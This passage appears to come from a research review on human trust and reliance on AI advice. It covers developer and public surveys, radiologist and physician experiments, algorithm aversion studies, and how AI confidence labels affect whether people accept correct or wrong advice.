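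The workflow had a larger effect on behaviour. Making people answer first is supposed to encourage them to think for themselves, and Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that it reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But in Spillner and colleagues' experiment, it increased over-reliance. The odds of agreeing with a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high in the two-step workflow, which would raise a rate of 40 percent to 51 percent. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on their own answer were more open to the AI's suggestion. However, the finding depends on the same four students for every participant, and it uses the traditional view, which also counts people who had made the AI's mistake on their own.

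Explanations had opposite effects on reported trust in the two workflows, as the average scores show.

| Workflow | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| Two-step | 3.20 | 3.34 |

Researchers might therefore have concluded that explanations reduce trust or that they increase it, depending on whether they tested only the one-step or only the two-step workflow. Spillner and colleagues think this may be one reason earlier studies disagree. However, the differences were small, and explanations had no clear effect on how often people followed the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Participants who felt they knew little about university studies reported less trust in the AI but relied on it about as much as the others.

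### Using what one does not trust

Surveys can show whether people who say they don't trust AI use it anyway, but they can't match trust scores to individual decisions. The largest recent one is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). Its main results were that 66 percent of people use AI regularly but only 46 percent are willing to trust it (The New Times, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*).

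If 66 percent of people use AI and 54 percent are not willing to trust it, the two groups add up to 120 percent, so at least 20 percent of people must use AI without being willing to trust it. The same calculation works for two surveys of programmers, the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website, and a survey of 1,095 developers in 87 countries by the project behind Solidity, a programming language for blockchain software.

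| Survey | Use AI | Do not trust it | Smallest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne and KPMG | 66% regularly | 54% not willing to trust it | 20% |
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | 79% | 46% distrust its accuracy | 25% |
| Solidity, 2025 | 88% at least monthly | 45% distrust its output | 33% |

The true overlaps are probably larger. The calculation assumes that the same people answered both questions, which may be only roughly true where respondents can skip questions.

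Programmers have come to use AI more and trust it less. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) puts the share of developers who use AI tools at 44 percent in 2023, 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025. TechRadar's *Developers are finding it hard to trust AI* (2025) reports that the share who distrusted the results rose from 31 percent in 2024 to 46 percent in 2025. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives two figures for the share who trusted AI's accuracy in 2025, 33 percent and 29 percent, the second down from 40 percent. Among people learning to program, use rose from 63 to 73 percent in a year, while the share with moderate or high trust fell from 49 to 37 percent.

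Part of the fall in trust may come from a change in the questionnaire. Stack Overflow warns that it added a neutral option in 2025, which would have drawn some people away from saying they trusted AI. But a neutral option should also have drawn people away from saying they distrusted it, and the share who said so rose by half. The respondents are also volunteers, and different people take part each year, so the survey can't show whether any individual lost trust while using AI more. Perhaps people who had recently started using AI were more sceptical than those who had started earlier.

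Surveys are better at finding out why people hold back. Developers' main complaint in 2025 was about answers that are almost right. ADTmag describes code that looks plausible and compiles but still wastes the programmer's time. Such errors are time-consuming because they are hard to spot, and a developer who has met a few has reason to check everything. Trust also varies widely between countries. Among the ten countries with the most respondents, Stack Overflow (2025) found the most trust in India, at 56 percent, followed by Ukraine at 41 percent. Italy was at 31 percent.

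This evidence counts against the plain version of the necessity claim, since millions of people evidently use AI that they don't trust. But people can use a tool without relying on what it produces. A programmer may ask an AI for code every day but always test it before using it, and throw half of it away.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) comes closer to this distinction. It asked how far people trust what AI tools and agents produce for their work. The 14,304 developers who answered each chose a description of when they trust AI, rather than a point on a scale from distrust to trust.

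| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow reports that 87 percent of developers have some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The 87 percent combines four answers that express trust, and it isn't comparable with the 31 percent because the 2025 survey offered different answers. A developer who ticked "somewhat distrust" in 2025 could tick "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without having changed their mind, since that answer describes verification at least as much as trust. The clearest case of trust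 is the 6.6 percent who trust AI with important decisions, where mistakes have serious consequences.

Developers' use of AI fits these answers. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73 percent of those who use AI coding assistants or agents use them daily. When they develop with AI, 67 percent generate code in areas they know well and 61 percent look for bugs, but only 20 percent use it to deploy, run or repair systems already in service. They seem to use it most where they can check the result and a mistake does little harm. Under those conditions, people can act without much trust. There may be other reasons, though, such as employers who don't allow AI on live systems.

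The Melbourne and KPMG survey suggests that people outside programming check AI's output less than programmers do. The New Times reports that 66 percent rely on the output without evaluating its accuracy and that 56 percent make mistakes in their work because of AI. About half of respondents don't feel they understand AI or when it is in use, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*. People with low trust in AI in general are evidently not always careful with a particular answer.

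None of these surveys can show that distrust changed a decision. To show that, a survey would have to record, for a specific piece of advice, what the person would have done without it, what they did, and whether the advice was right. A developer who reports distrusting AI may have rejected correct code, caught a serious bug, or pasted in an answer without reading it.

### Trust and decisions in organisations

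In *Decision-Making in Complex Systems Using AI-Based Decision Support*, Bondac, Stanescu and colleagues (2026) try to link trust to decisions using only a questionnaire. Between September and November 2025, they used professional networks and social media to survey 324 people in Romanian organisations, 56 percent of whom were managers. Respondents rated five statements on each of six topics: the quality and transparency of the AI's data, their trust in the AI, its usefulness, its ease of use, their intention to adopt it, and how far it makes decisions faster, more coherent and better informed.

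Bondac and colleagues then drew a diagram with arrows showing which topics influence which, and estimated the strength of each arrow. If an arrow runs from topic A to topic B, its *path coefficient* is the number of standard deviations B's score rises when A's score rises by one standard deviation and the scores of the other topics pointing to B stay the same. In their diagram, trust raises the intention to adopt AI through four routes.

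| Route from trust to the intention to adopt AI | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.311 | 0.31 |
| Through usefulness | 0.229 × 0.352 | 0.08 |
| Through ease of use | 0.482 × 0.135 | 0.07 |
| Through ease of use, then usefulness | 0.482 × 0.597 × 0.352 | 0.10 |

Together these come to 0.56. The arrow from intention to efficient decisions has a coefficient of 0.544, so a rise of one standard deviation in trust goes with a rise of about 0.30 standard deviations (0.56 × 0.544) in reported efficiency. If the diagram is right, this modestly supports the outcome claim, including the part about speed.

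But the researchers chose the direction of the arrows, and the data can't confirm it. People may come to trust a system because they find it easy to use, or because they have already decided to adopt it. Efficiency was also self-reported, and nobody compared the respondents' opinions with how long their decisions took or how they turned out. Bondac and colleagues describe their sample as representative of Romanian organisations, but people who answer an online invitation about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

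Respondents' overall opinion of AI could be a simpler explanation for much of the result. The more people like AI, the more they will tend to agree that its data are good, that it deserves trust and that it improves decisions. The correlations seem to fit this explanation. The diagram has no direct arrow from data quality to efficiency and makes trust the first step between them, yet ratings of data quality correlate more strongly with reported efficiency (0.82) than with trust (0.78).

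## Experiments with one person and one AI adviser: what under-reliance costs

Experiments can measure what people lose when they discount good advice, because the researcher chooses the advice, knows the right answer and can withhold the advice for comparison. The loss can be large. But in an experiment with professional radiologists, an accurate AI sometimes made their judgements worse, which discounting does not explain.

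### An accurate AI that did not help

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients. Some X-rays came with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. The history gave the radiologists the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which the AI lacked.

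For each condition, the radiologists gave a probability that the patient had it and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared these answers with the combined judgement of five experienced chest specialists. A radiologist who gave a 70 percent probability to a condition that the specialists judged present had an error of 0.30. The average error was 0.22.

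The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, and most of the radiologists would have come closer to the specialists' assessments by copying its predictions. Seeing those predictions shrank the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18 percent but did not reduce their average error. Seeing the clinical history reduced that error by 4 percent. The radiologists also took about 4 percent longer when they saw the AI's predictions.

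The average stayed flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when its prediction fell in the middle of the range. It helped radiologists who would have been unsure without it, and harmed those who would have been confident, and usually right, that the patient was healthy. Someone who used information perfectly would never do worse on average with more of it, since she could disregard it. The radiologists must therefore have been combining the AI's predictions with their own judgement incorrectly.

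### Too little weight, and the same shadow counted twice

Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist combines the two with a formula. Written in terms of odds, it is

odds after the advice = (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b* × (odds before the advice)^*d*

The strength of the AI's evidence is the probability of its prediction if the patient has the condition, divided by the probability of the same prediction if the patient does not. An ideal decision-maker gives both sources full weight, so *b* and *d* are both 1. She also calculates the strength of the AI's evidence given what she already knows, because the AI's prediction may partly reflect things she has noticed too.

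In the best-fitting version of the formula, the radiologists gave their own judgement a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*. The radiologists made a second error, *signal dependence neglect*, by treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own although both came from the same X-ray.

The two errors have different consequences. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20 percent chance of a condition (odds of 0.25) and recommends follow-up whenever the chance is above one third. That threshold fits the radiologists' own choices, which implied that a false alarm was typically half as bad as a missed diagnosis. The AI's prediction, correctly interpreted, multiplies the odds by 6. An ideal decision-maker would raise the estimate to 60 percent and recommend follow-up. The radiologist gives the AI a weight of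 0.26, so she raises her estimate only to 28 percent and doesn't recommend follow-up. She misses the benefit of the advice, but makes the same decision she would have made without it.

If the AI's evidence were stronger and multiplied the odds by 20, her estimate would rise to 35 percent and the ideal decision-maker's to 83 percent, and both would recommend follow-up. When underweighting is her only error, her belief always ends up between her starting belief and the ideal decision-maker's, so she changes her decision only when the ideal decision-maker would too. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person who makes only this error is always better off with the AI's advice than without it, judged by what she could have known at the time. If she distrusts the AI so much that she ignores it, she decides exactly as well as she would without it.

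Double counting can do harm. Suppose 10 percent of patients have the condition, and the radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30 percent. The AI's estimate is also 30 percent, based on the same shadow. This adds no new information, so she should stay at 30 percent and not recommend follow-up. But if she treats the AI's estimate as independent, it looks like strong evidence because it is three times the usual rate. Giving both estimates full weight would take her to 62 percent. Giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.26 would take her to 38 percent, which is still enough for an unnecessary follow-up.

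In this example, her reluctance to believe the AI limits the damage. The mistake would get worse if someone persuaded her to trust the AI more without explaining how much its evidence overlaps with hers.

The data contain a sign of this error. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, seeing it made radiologists raise their probabilities on average, whereas an ideal decision-maker would have lowered them. If radiologists had only underweighted the prediction, they would still have lowered their probabilities, but by less than the ideal decision-maker.

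Agarwal and colleagues also estimate how the AI's advice would affect different kinds of user. They divide the cases by how the AI's prediction looks to someone who ignores the overlap. In the table, negative numbers mean that the advice reduced the error. The last row is the average across all kinds of case, weighted by the share of each.

| If the user ignores the overlap, the AI's evidence looks | Share of cases | Actual radiologists | Ideal user | User who only underweights | User who makes both errors |
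|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stronger than it is | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 | −0.143 | −0.018 |
| Stronger than it is | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 | −0.008 | +0.001 |
| To point the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 | −0.060 | +0.023 |
| Average | | +0.002 | −0.077 | −0.054 | +0.001 |

An ideal user would have cut the average error by about a third, from roughly 0.22. Underweighting the AI would alone have removed 30 percent of that gain, and adding the second error would have removed the rest. The 30 percent is only a rough estimate, because the column for underweighting comes from a version of the formula that fits the data less well and gives the AI a weight of 0.53. At a weight of 0.26, the loss would be larger.

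Whether this underweighting amounts to distrust is debatable. It does in Lee and See's broad sense, since the radiologists trusted the AI less than its abilities warranted. But in a survey at the end, only 16 percent of participants thought the AI was inaccurate and 13 percent thought it was unlikely to help in practice. Most of those who gave it too little weight evidently did not have a low opinion of it. Agarwal and colleagues do not say whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI worked.

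The evidence supports a mild form of the uptake claim, since radiologists who underrate an AI benefit less from it. It offers less support for the outcome claim, because a radiologist who gives the AI too little weight does worse than she could have, but no worse than she would have on her own.

### Dividing the cases

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's prediction with their own judgment, one solution is to let the AI or the radiologist decide some cases alone. Agarwal and colleagues work out a policy that uses the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, to a radiologist who can see the prediction, or to a radiologist who can't. They weigh the cost of errors against a radiologist's time, about $10 per patient.

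The best choice depends on how much a missed diagnosis costs. Below about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, more cases should go to radiologists, up to 51 percent, mostly without the AI's prediction. The AI keeps the cases it is confident about because it does better alone, even where its advice improves radiologists' judgements. Radiologists get the uncertain cases, where the AI's advice tends to mislead them. The version of the policy with the fewest costly errors would also save $4.90 of radiologists' time per case compared with having unassisted radiologists read every case.

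For ideal users, the best policy would send many more cases to a radiologist who could see the prediction, once a missed diagnosis cost much more than $100. The argument for separating people from the AI therefore depends on errors that training might correct. The analysis also considers one condition at a time and assumes that radiologists would read X-rays in the same way under the new policy. They might read them differently, because radiologists who know that the AI handles the clear cases can infer that its predictions for the others were uncertain.

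Under this policy, most radiologists could make a diagnosis without trusting the AI, but the hospital would have to trust it a great deal because nobody would check the cases it decided alone.

### The same advice under two labels

Agarwal and colleagues varied whether people received advice, but not how much they trusted it. One way to vary trust is to give everyone the same advice and change only its supposed source. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, did this with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading X-rays. Each doctor saw eight chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts prepared all the advice, but one group was told it came from "CHEST-AI" and the other that it came from an experienced radiologist, "Dr. S. Johnson". Both were described as performing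 as well as experts in the field.

The doctors rated each piece of advice from 1 to 7 on how far they agreed with it, how useful it was, how much they trusted its source and whether they would consult that source again. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI, and about one point lower when it was wrong. The other doctors showed no clear preference between the two sources.

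The radiologists thought less of the AI but still followed its advice. The label did not clearly affect diagnoses in either group, but the accuracy of the advice did. Radiologists performed 40 percent better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors 38 percent better. Among the radiologists, 28 percent got the diagnosis wrong both times they received inaccurate advice, as did 42 percent of the other doctors.

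This counts against the uptake claim, at least for mild distrust, but the experiment was small enough to miss a moderate effect. Within the margin of error, the label could have changed radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of two. No doctor worked without advice, so the results can't show whether either label led doctors to use the advice too little. Gaube and colleagues also counted a doctor as correct for rejecting a wrong diagnosis, even if the doctor's alternative was wrong too.

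Outside medicine, an AI label can make advice more persuasive. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them an estimate of 163 pounds attributed either to an algorithm or to other participants, and let them revise their guess. The estimate was the average of earlier participants' guesses, so both descriptions were honest. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when people thought the estimate came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. The man weighed 164 pounds, so relying more on the advice made people more accurate.

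The same preference for algorithmic advice appeared when people predicted the popularity of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected people to prefer human advice. In another experiment, in which participants earned a bonus for accuracy, 88 percent chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, and 66 percent chose it over their own. None of the participants in these experiments had seen the algorithm make a mistake, and seeing one can put people off using it.

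People can prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's and still give it too little weight. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had based its estimate on the guesses of 314 people. An average of so many guesses is nearly always better than one person's, so the best weight was close to 1, but participants gave it 0.34. They gave a single other person's guess 0.24, when 0.5 would have been best. The shortfall was larger for the algorithm, although people preferred it. Much of what looks like distrust of AI may be people's ordinary attachment to their own opinions.

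Experience can strengthen people's attachment to their own judgment. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public on three forecasts, such as whether Britain would begin the formal process of leaving the European Union by July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm, and with algorithmic advice they were less accurate than the public. Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the advice made the professionals' forecasts less accurate.

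That conclusion rests on very little evidence. The advice gave a 12 percent chance of sanctions in response to a cyber attack, and the sanctions happened. Over the three forecasts, the advice scored worse than answering 50 percent every time would have. Doubting it was reasonable, even if the professionals' own forecasts were no better.

### When the AI is better than the person

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that compared people working with an AI to people alone and AI alone. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper expresses each result in standard deviations so that different tasks can be compared.

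On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when the person was the better of the two, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Researchers have studied explanations and displays of the AI's confidence a great deal, but neither made a significant difference.

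One of the studies shows the pattern especially clearly, because it used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Departing from the AI's advice left people with a net four fewer right answers per 100 when judging hotel reviews, but seventeen more when identifying birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

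These results can't show why people rejected correct advice. They also cover only tasks that the person and the AI could each do alone, and most of the AI systems were much weaker than today's. If AI systems keep improving, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where people do more harm than good when they depart from the advice.

### Doctors with language models

The first trials of doctors assisted by language models, including GPT-4, produced mixed results. Recent trials use stronger models and record more of what doctors do with the advice.

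In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries on 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an answer from an assistant built on the language model Llama-4 Scout, together with passages from medical sources. They judged whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Some of that gain might have come from reconsidering the question, since no doctors did so without the AI.

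In the published counts, the assistant was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5 percent), so doctors who always copied it would have been right about 5 percentage points more often than they were. Most of the difference comes from cases where the doctor and the assistant disagreed and one of them was right.

| First answer | AI's answer | What the doctor did | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Adopted the AI's answer | 110 |
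| Wrong | Right | Did not adopt it | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | Kept the first answer | 31 |
| Right | Wrong | Gave up the first answer | 17 |

When the doctors and the AI disagreed, the doctors switched to the AI's answer in 64.3 percent of the cases where it was right (relative AI reliance) and kept their own in 64.6 percent of the cases where they were right (relative self-reliance). Because the AI was right in 171 of these 219 disagreements, the doctors were wrong in 61 of the cases where they kept their own answer and right in 31.

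The sources strongly influenced which of the AI's answers doctors accepted. When doctors thought at least one source supported the AI, they adopted 77 percent of its correct answers but resisted only 35 percent of its wrong ones. When they saw no support, they adopted 34 percent of the correct answers and resisted 92 percent of the wrong ones.

When doctors disagreed with the AI and no source seemed to support its answer, they rejected 23 of its 25 wrong answers but also 33 of its 50 correct ones. Even in these cases, they would have done better to follow the AI every time. The sources were also a poor safeguard against the AI's errors, because doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support a wrong one. However, the doctors' judgements of the sources may not have caused these choices. Chanda and colleagues told them to judge the sources separately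 from the answer, but a doctor who already leaned towards the AI's answer may have been quicker to see support for it.

Doctors in real consultations rarely choose from a list of answers. An updated version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial from April 2026 in which 101 US doctors wrote plans for patients in free text. The cases came from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Each doctor handled two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions for these cases by how much good or harm they would do, and a program scored the plans against those ratings.

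Access to AI improved the doctors' plans, but they still scored below those of leading models working alone. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the doctors then left out, much as the clinicians in Nairobi did. The doctors also had something to add, since combining their own plans with every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them would have produced plans that outscored both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they used it.

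Distrust may explain some of these omissions, but the transcripts don't show the doctors' reasons. Some may have left out advice about counselling and follow-up because they did not consider it part of their job, and the scoring penalised anything they left implicit. Others barely consulted the AI. Doctors who used it sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. They scored higher than those who did not use it, but they had chosen to use it, so they may have differed in skill or had easier cases. Wu and colleagues treat that comparison as exploratory.

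### Stakes, practice and delay

Participants in these experiments can't harm a patient or face a lawsuit. Doctors in Gaube and colleagues' experiment spent 10 to 15 minutes on an online survey in return for entry into a raffle. If mistakes had consequences, people might check advice more carefully, or follow it more readily to protect themselves from blame.

Agarwal and colleagues tested part of this by offering some radiologists a chance to earn $120 for accuracy, but it made no significant difference. The participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients in hospital, which suggests the participants took the task seriously. However, a bonus is a poor substitute for liability and can't reproduce the pressure of a waiting patient.

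A larger gap is that these experiments gave people little practice with the adviser. Wu and colleagues' doctors handled six cases each, Gaube and colleagues' eight, and Chanda and colleagues' sixteen. That is too few for people to learn where an adviser tends to be wrong, even if they find out after each case whether it was right. Agarwal and colleagues showed their radiologists fifty examples of the AI's predictions beforehand, and some of the radiologists then read 60 patients four times each. But the researchers leave open whether training or longer experience would correct the two errors. They cite a 2026 reanalysis by Daniel Martin, which found that radiologists with a more accurate idea of their own ability gained more from the AI. Helping people judge their own ability may therefore matter as much as helping them judge the adviser.

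Small trials can also fail to detect harms from distrust that would matter in a hospital. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a trial designed with 35 doctors per group, enough to detect a difference of 16 percent in diagnostic performance. If distrust made doctors miss 5 percent of their diagnoses, a trial of that size would probably not detect it.

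There is even less evidence about delay. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) could combine only three studies that measured time. On average, language models added 0.4 minutes, but the margin of error ranged from about four minutes saved to about five minutes added. We can't tell from this average whether a doctor took longer because she doubted the advice or because she had more to read.

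## Experiments on what builds, breaks and calibrates trust

Many measures change how often people follow AI advice, but few help them follow the right advice. The person in the earlier example adopted 36 of an AI's 60 correct recommendations and rejected 34 of its 40 wrong ones, which gave her 70 right answers. Suppose a reassuring message persuades her to accept half of the advice she used to reject, correct and wrong alike. She gains 12 right answers and loses 17, ending up with 65. She had been using the AI less than its record justified, yet using it more made her less accurate. A signal that helped her accept the same 12 correct recommendations without accepting any more wrong ones would have given her 82 right answers.

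### Seeing an adviser fail

Seeing an adviser make mistakes can lead people to distrust its good advice too. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies in which students used an automated aid to help them judge whether slides of army terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had been told why the aid might err. Those given this explanation trusted the aid more and relied on it more. But the explanation didn't identify the slides on which the aid was wrong, so it could presumably raise trust in a poor aid as easily as in a good one.

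The best-known experiments on this subject are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants forecast how well students had done on a business degree, or where US states ranked for airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts more accurately. Some participants first saw how the model performed, some saw how a person performed, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or the person's. That person was the participant themselves in all but one experiment, which used an earlier participant.

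*Algorithm aversion* is reluctance to use an algorithm that outperforms the human alternative. People who had watched both the model and the human make forecasts were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform, although 83 percent of those who watched both had seen the model do better. The last column of the table gives this difference as a correlation, calculated from the published test statistics, where 0 means that watching made no difference.

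| Task and human alternative | Participants | Model's average error | Human's average error | Link between watching both and rejecting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, own forecasts | 361 | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | 0.38 |
| Students, another person's forecasts | 354 | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | 0.23 |
| Airline passengers, own forecasts | 410 | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks | 0.12 |
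| Airline passengers, own forecasts, repeated | 1,036 | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks | 0.15 |

Some of the lost confidence was reasonable. Participants had heard that the student model was sophisticated and built by thoughtful analysts, then saw it miss by about 23 percentiles on average. Answering 50 every time would have missed by an average of 25 if the students were spread evenly over the percentiles. In the first experiment, confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among people who hadn't seen it perform and 2.6 among those who had. The mistake was betting on the human forecaster, who was even less accurate. Seeing their own larger errors did not clearly reduce people's confidence in themselves, and most of those who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human.

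The effect was much weaker in the airline experiments, where the model's error was about half the participants'. People may be less averse to an algorithm whose advantage they can easily see, though the tasks and payments also differed. Betting on the student model would have earned participants an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts, so the wrong choice cost only 40 cents on average.

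Later experiments examined why people forgive algorithms less. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that consumers avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Stressing an algorithm's ability to learn made people less averse to it. That message corrects a false belief about systems that do learn, but it misinforms users of a program that nobody updates, which will repeat its errors.

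How harshly people judge an algorithm's errors also depends on whether they see algorithms as the usual method. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two studies with 1,199 participants in total, one about college admissions and the other about quality control of loudspeakers. In the admissions study, 594 people read about a college that tested either an admissions officer or an algorithm on picking out 30 students who had failed to graduate. In both versions, 16 of the 30 were missed. Participants rated how serious and worrying the errors were, from 1 to 6. When the story presented human officers as the usual method, the algorithm's errors scored 5.01 and the officer's 4.23. When it presented algorithms as the usual method, the gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31. With algorithms as the convention, participants even showed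 a bias against humans who had erred when making recommendations for the future. If this holds outside invented stories, algorithm aversion should fade as AI becomes ordinary, even where the AI performs poorly.

Researchers don't always use the term "algorithm aversion" in the same way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the public rejected correct algorithmic advice in 45.1 percent of cases and people at the US Military Academy at West Point in 44.4 percent, and calls this algorithm aversion. By the definitions used here, it is under-reliance. To show an aversion to algorithms in particular, a study would have to compare these rates with how often the same people reject correct advice from a person. When Logg and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice, people preferred the algorithm's.

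### A little control

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) then tested a remedy. In its first experiment, 288 people forecast how 20 school students had done in a mathematics test. They learned that a statistical model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to choose between the model's unaltered forecasts and their own, 32 percent chose the model, compared with 76 percent when they could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles.

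The amount of control people had hardly mattered, as long as they had some. In another experiment, with 816 people, 47 percent chose a model they couldn't adjust. The share was 71 percent when they could adjust it by either 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68 percent when they could adjust it by 2. People didn't use all the freedom they had. Those allowed 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by 1.33 on average.

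An adjustment of 2 percentiles makes little difference to a forecast that typically misses by 17.5. The improvement in accuracy therefore came from using the model, and very little of it came from people's skill in correcting it. Giving people more freedom to change the forecasts could cancel the benefit. In an experiment where 1,040 people forecast airline passenger ranks, 77 percent of those who could completely overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts chose to use it, but as a group they were no more accurate than people who couldn't change anything. Those who used the model made large changes to its forecasts, and those who rejected it forecast especially badly.

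In a fourth experiment, 818 people worked with the model and then learned how well they had done. Those who had been able to modify its forecasts were more satisfied, more tolerant of its errors and more willing to use it again than those who had to accept them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) later repeated the basic comparison with 280 people and added a model that showed how it reached its predictions. People were again more willing to use the model when they could adjust its predictions, but seeing how it worked had no clear effect.

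Decision support already includes this remedy, because the person makes the final decision. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first two experiments on control, one group saw every forecast and used it as they liked, and did better than people who faced the all-or-nothing choice. The refusals seen in 2015 may therefore have more to do with handing over a decision than with taking advice. But the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study had complete control and still gave the AI too little weight.

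### Confidence scores

A statement of confidence can differ from case to case, so it could help people sort good advice from bad, depending on how accurate the confidence scores are. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people each answered 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers. They answered each puzzle alone, saw an AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on 10 of the 20.

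In eight puzzles, the AI's confidence label matched its answer, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. The label was backwards in seven puzzles and medium in five. The AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label matched and by 2 points when it was backwards.

Fregosi and colleagues use odds to report how people responded to the advice. Converted to percentages, the odds are close to the rates used earlier for reliance on the AI and self-reliance.

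| AI's stated confidence | Wrong first answers that people corrected when the AI was right | Right first answers that people kept when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 65% | 68% |
| Medium | 41% | 93% |
| Low | 14% | 88% |

High-confidence labels made people accept more advice and low-confidence labels made them reject more, whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants did little to tell right advice from wrong themselves, so the results depended on whether the labels matched the advice's correctness. When they matched, people corrected 65 percent of their mistakes and kept 88 percent of their right answers. When the labels were reversed, people corrected only 14 percent of their mistakes and kept 68 percent of their right answers. Overall accuracy still didn't fall with the reversed labels, because most first answers were already wrong and there were few right ones to lose.

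Participants would have been wise to ignore the confidence labels, which were barely better than chance. Of the 15 that said high or low, eight correctly indicated whether the advice was right and seven did not. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed the mismatch, because they rated the advice as slightly more useful when the label matched (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But stated confidence affected those ratings far more (2.48 for high, 1.87 for low). All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in puzzle difficulty may explain part of the results.

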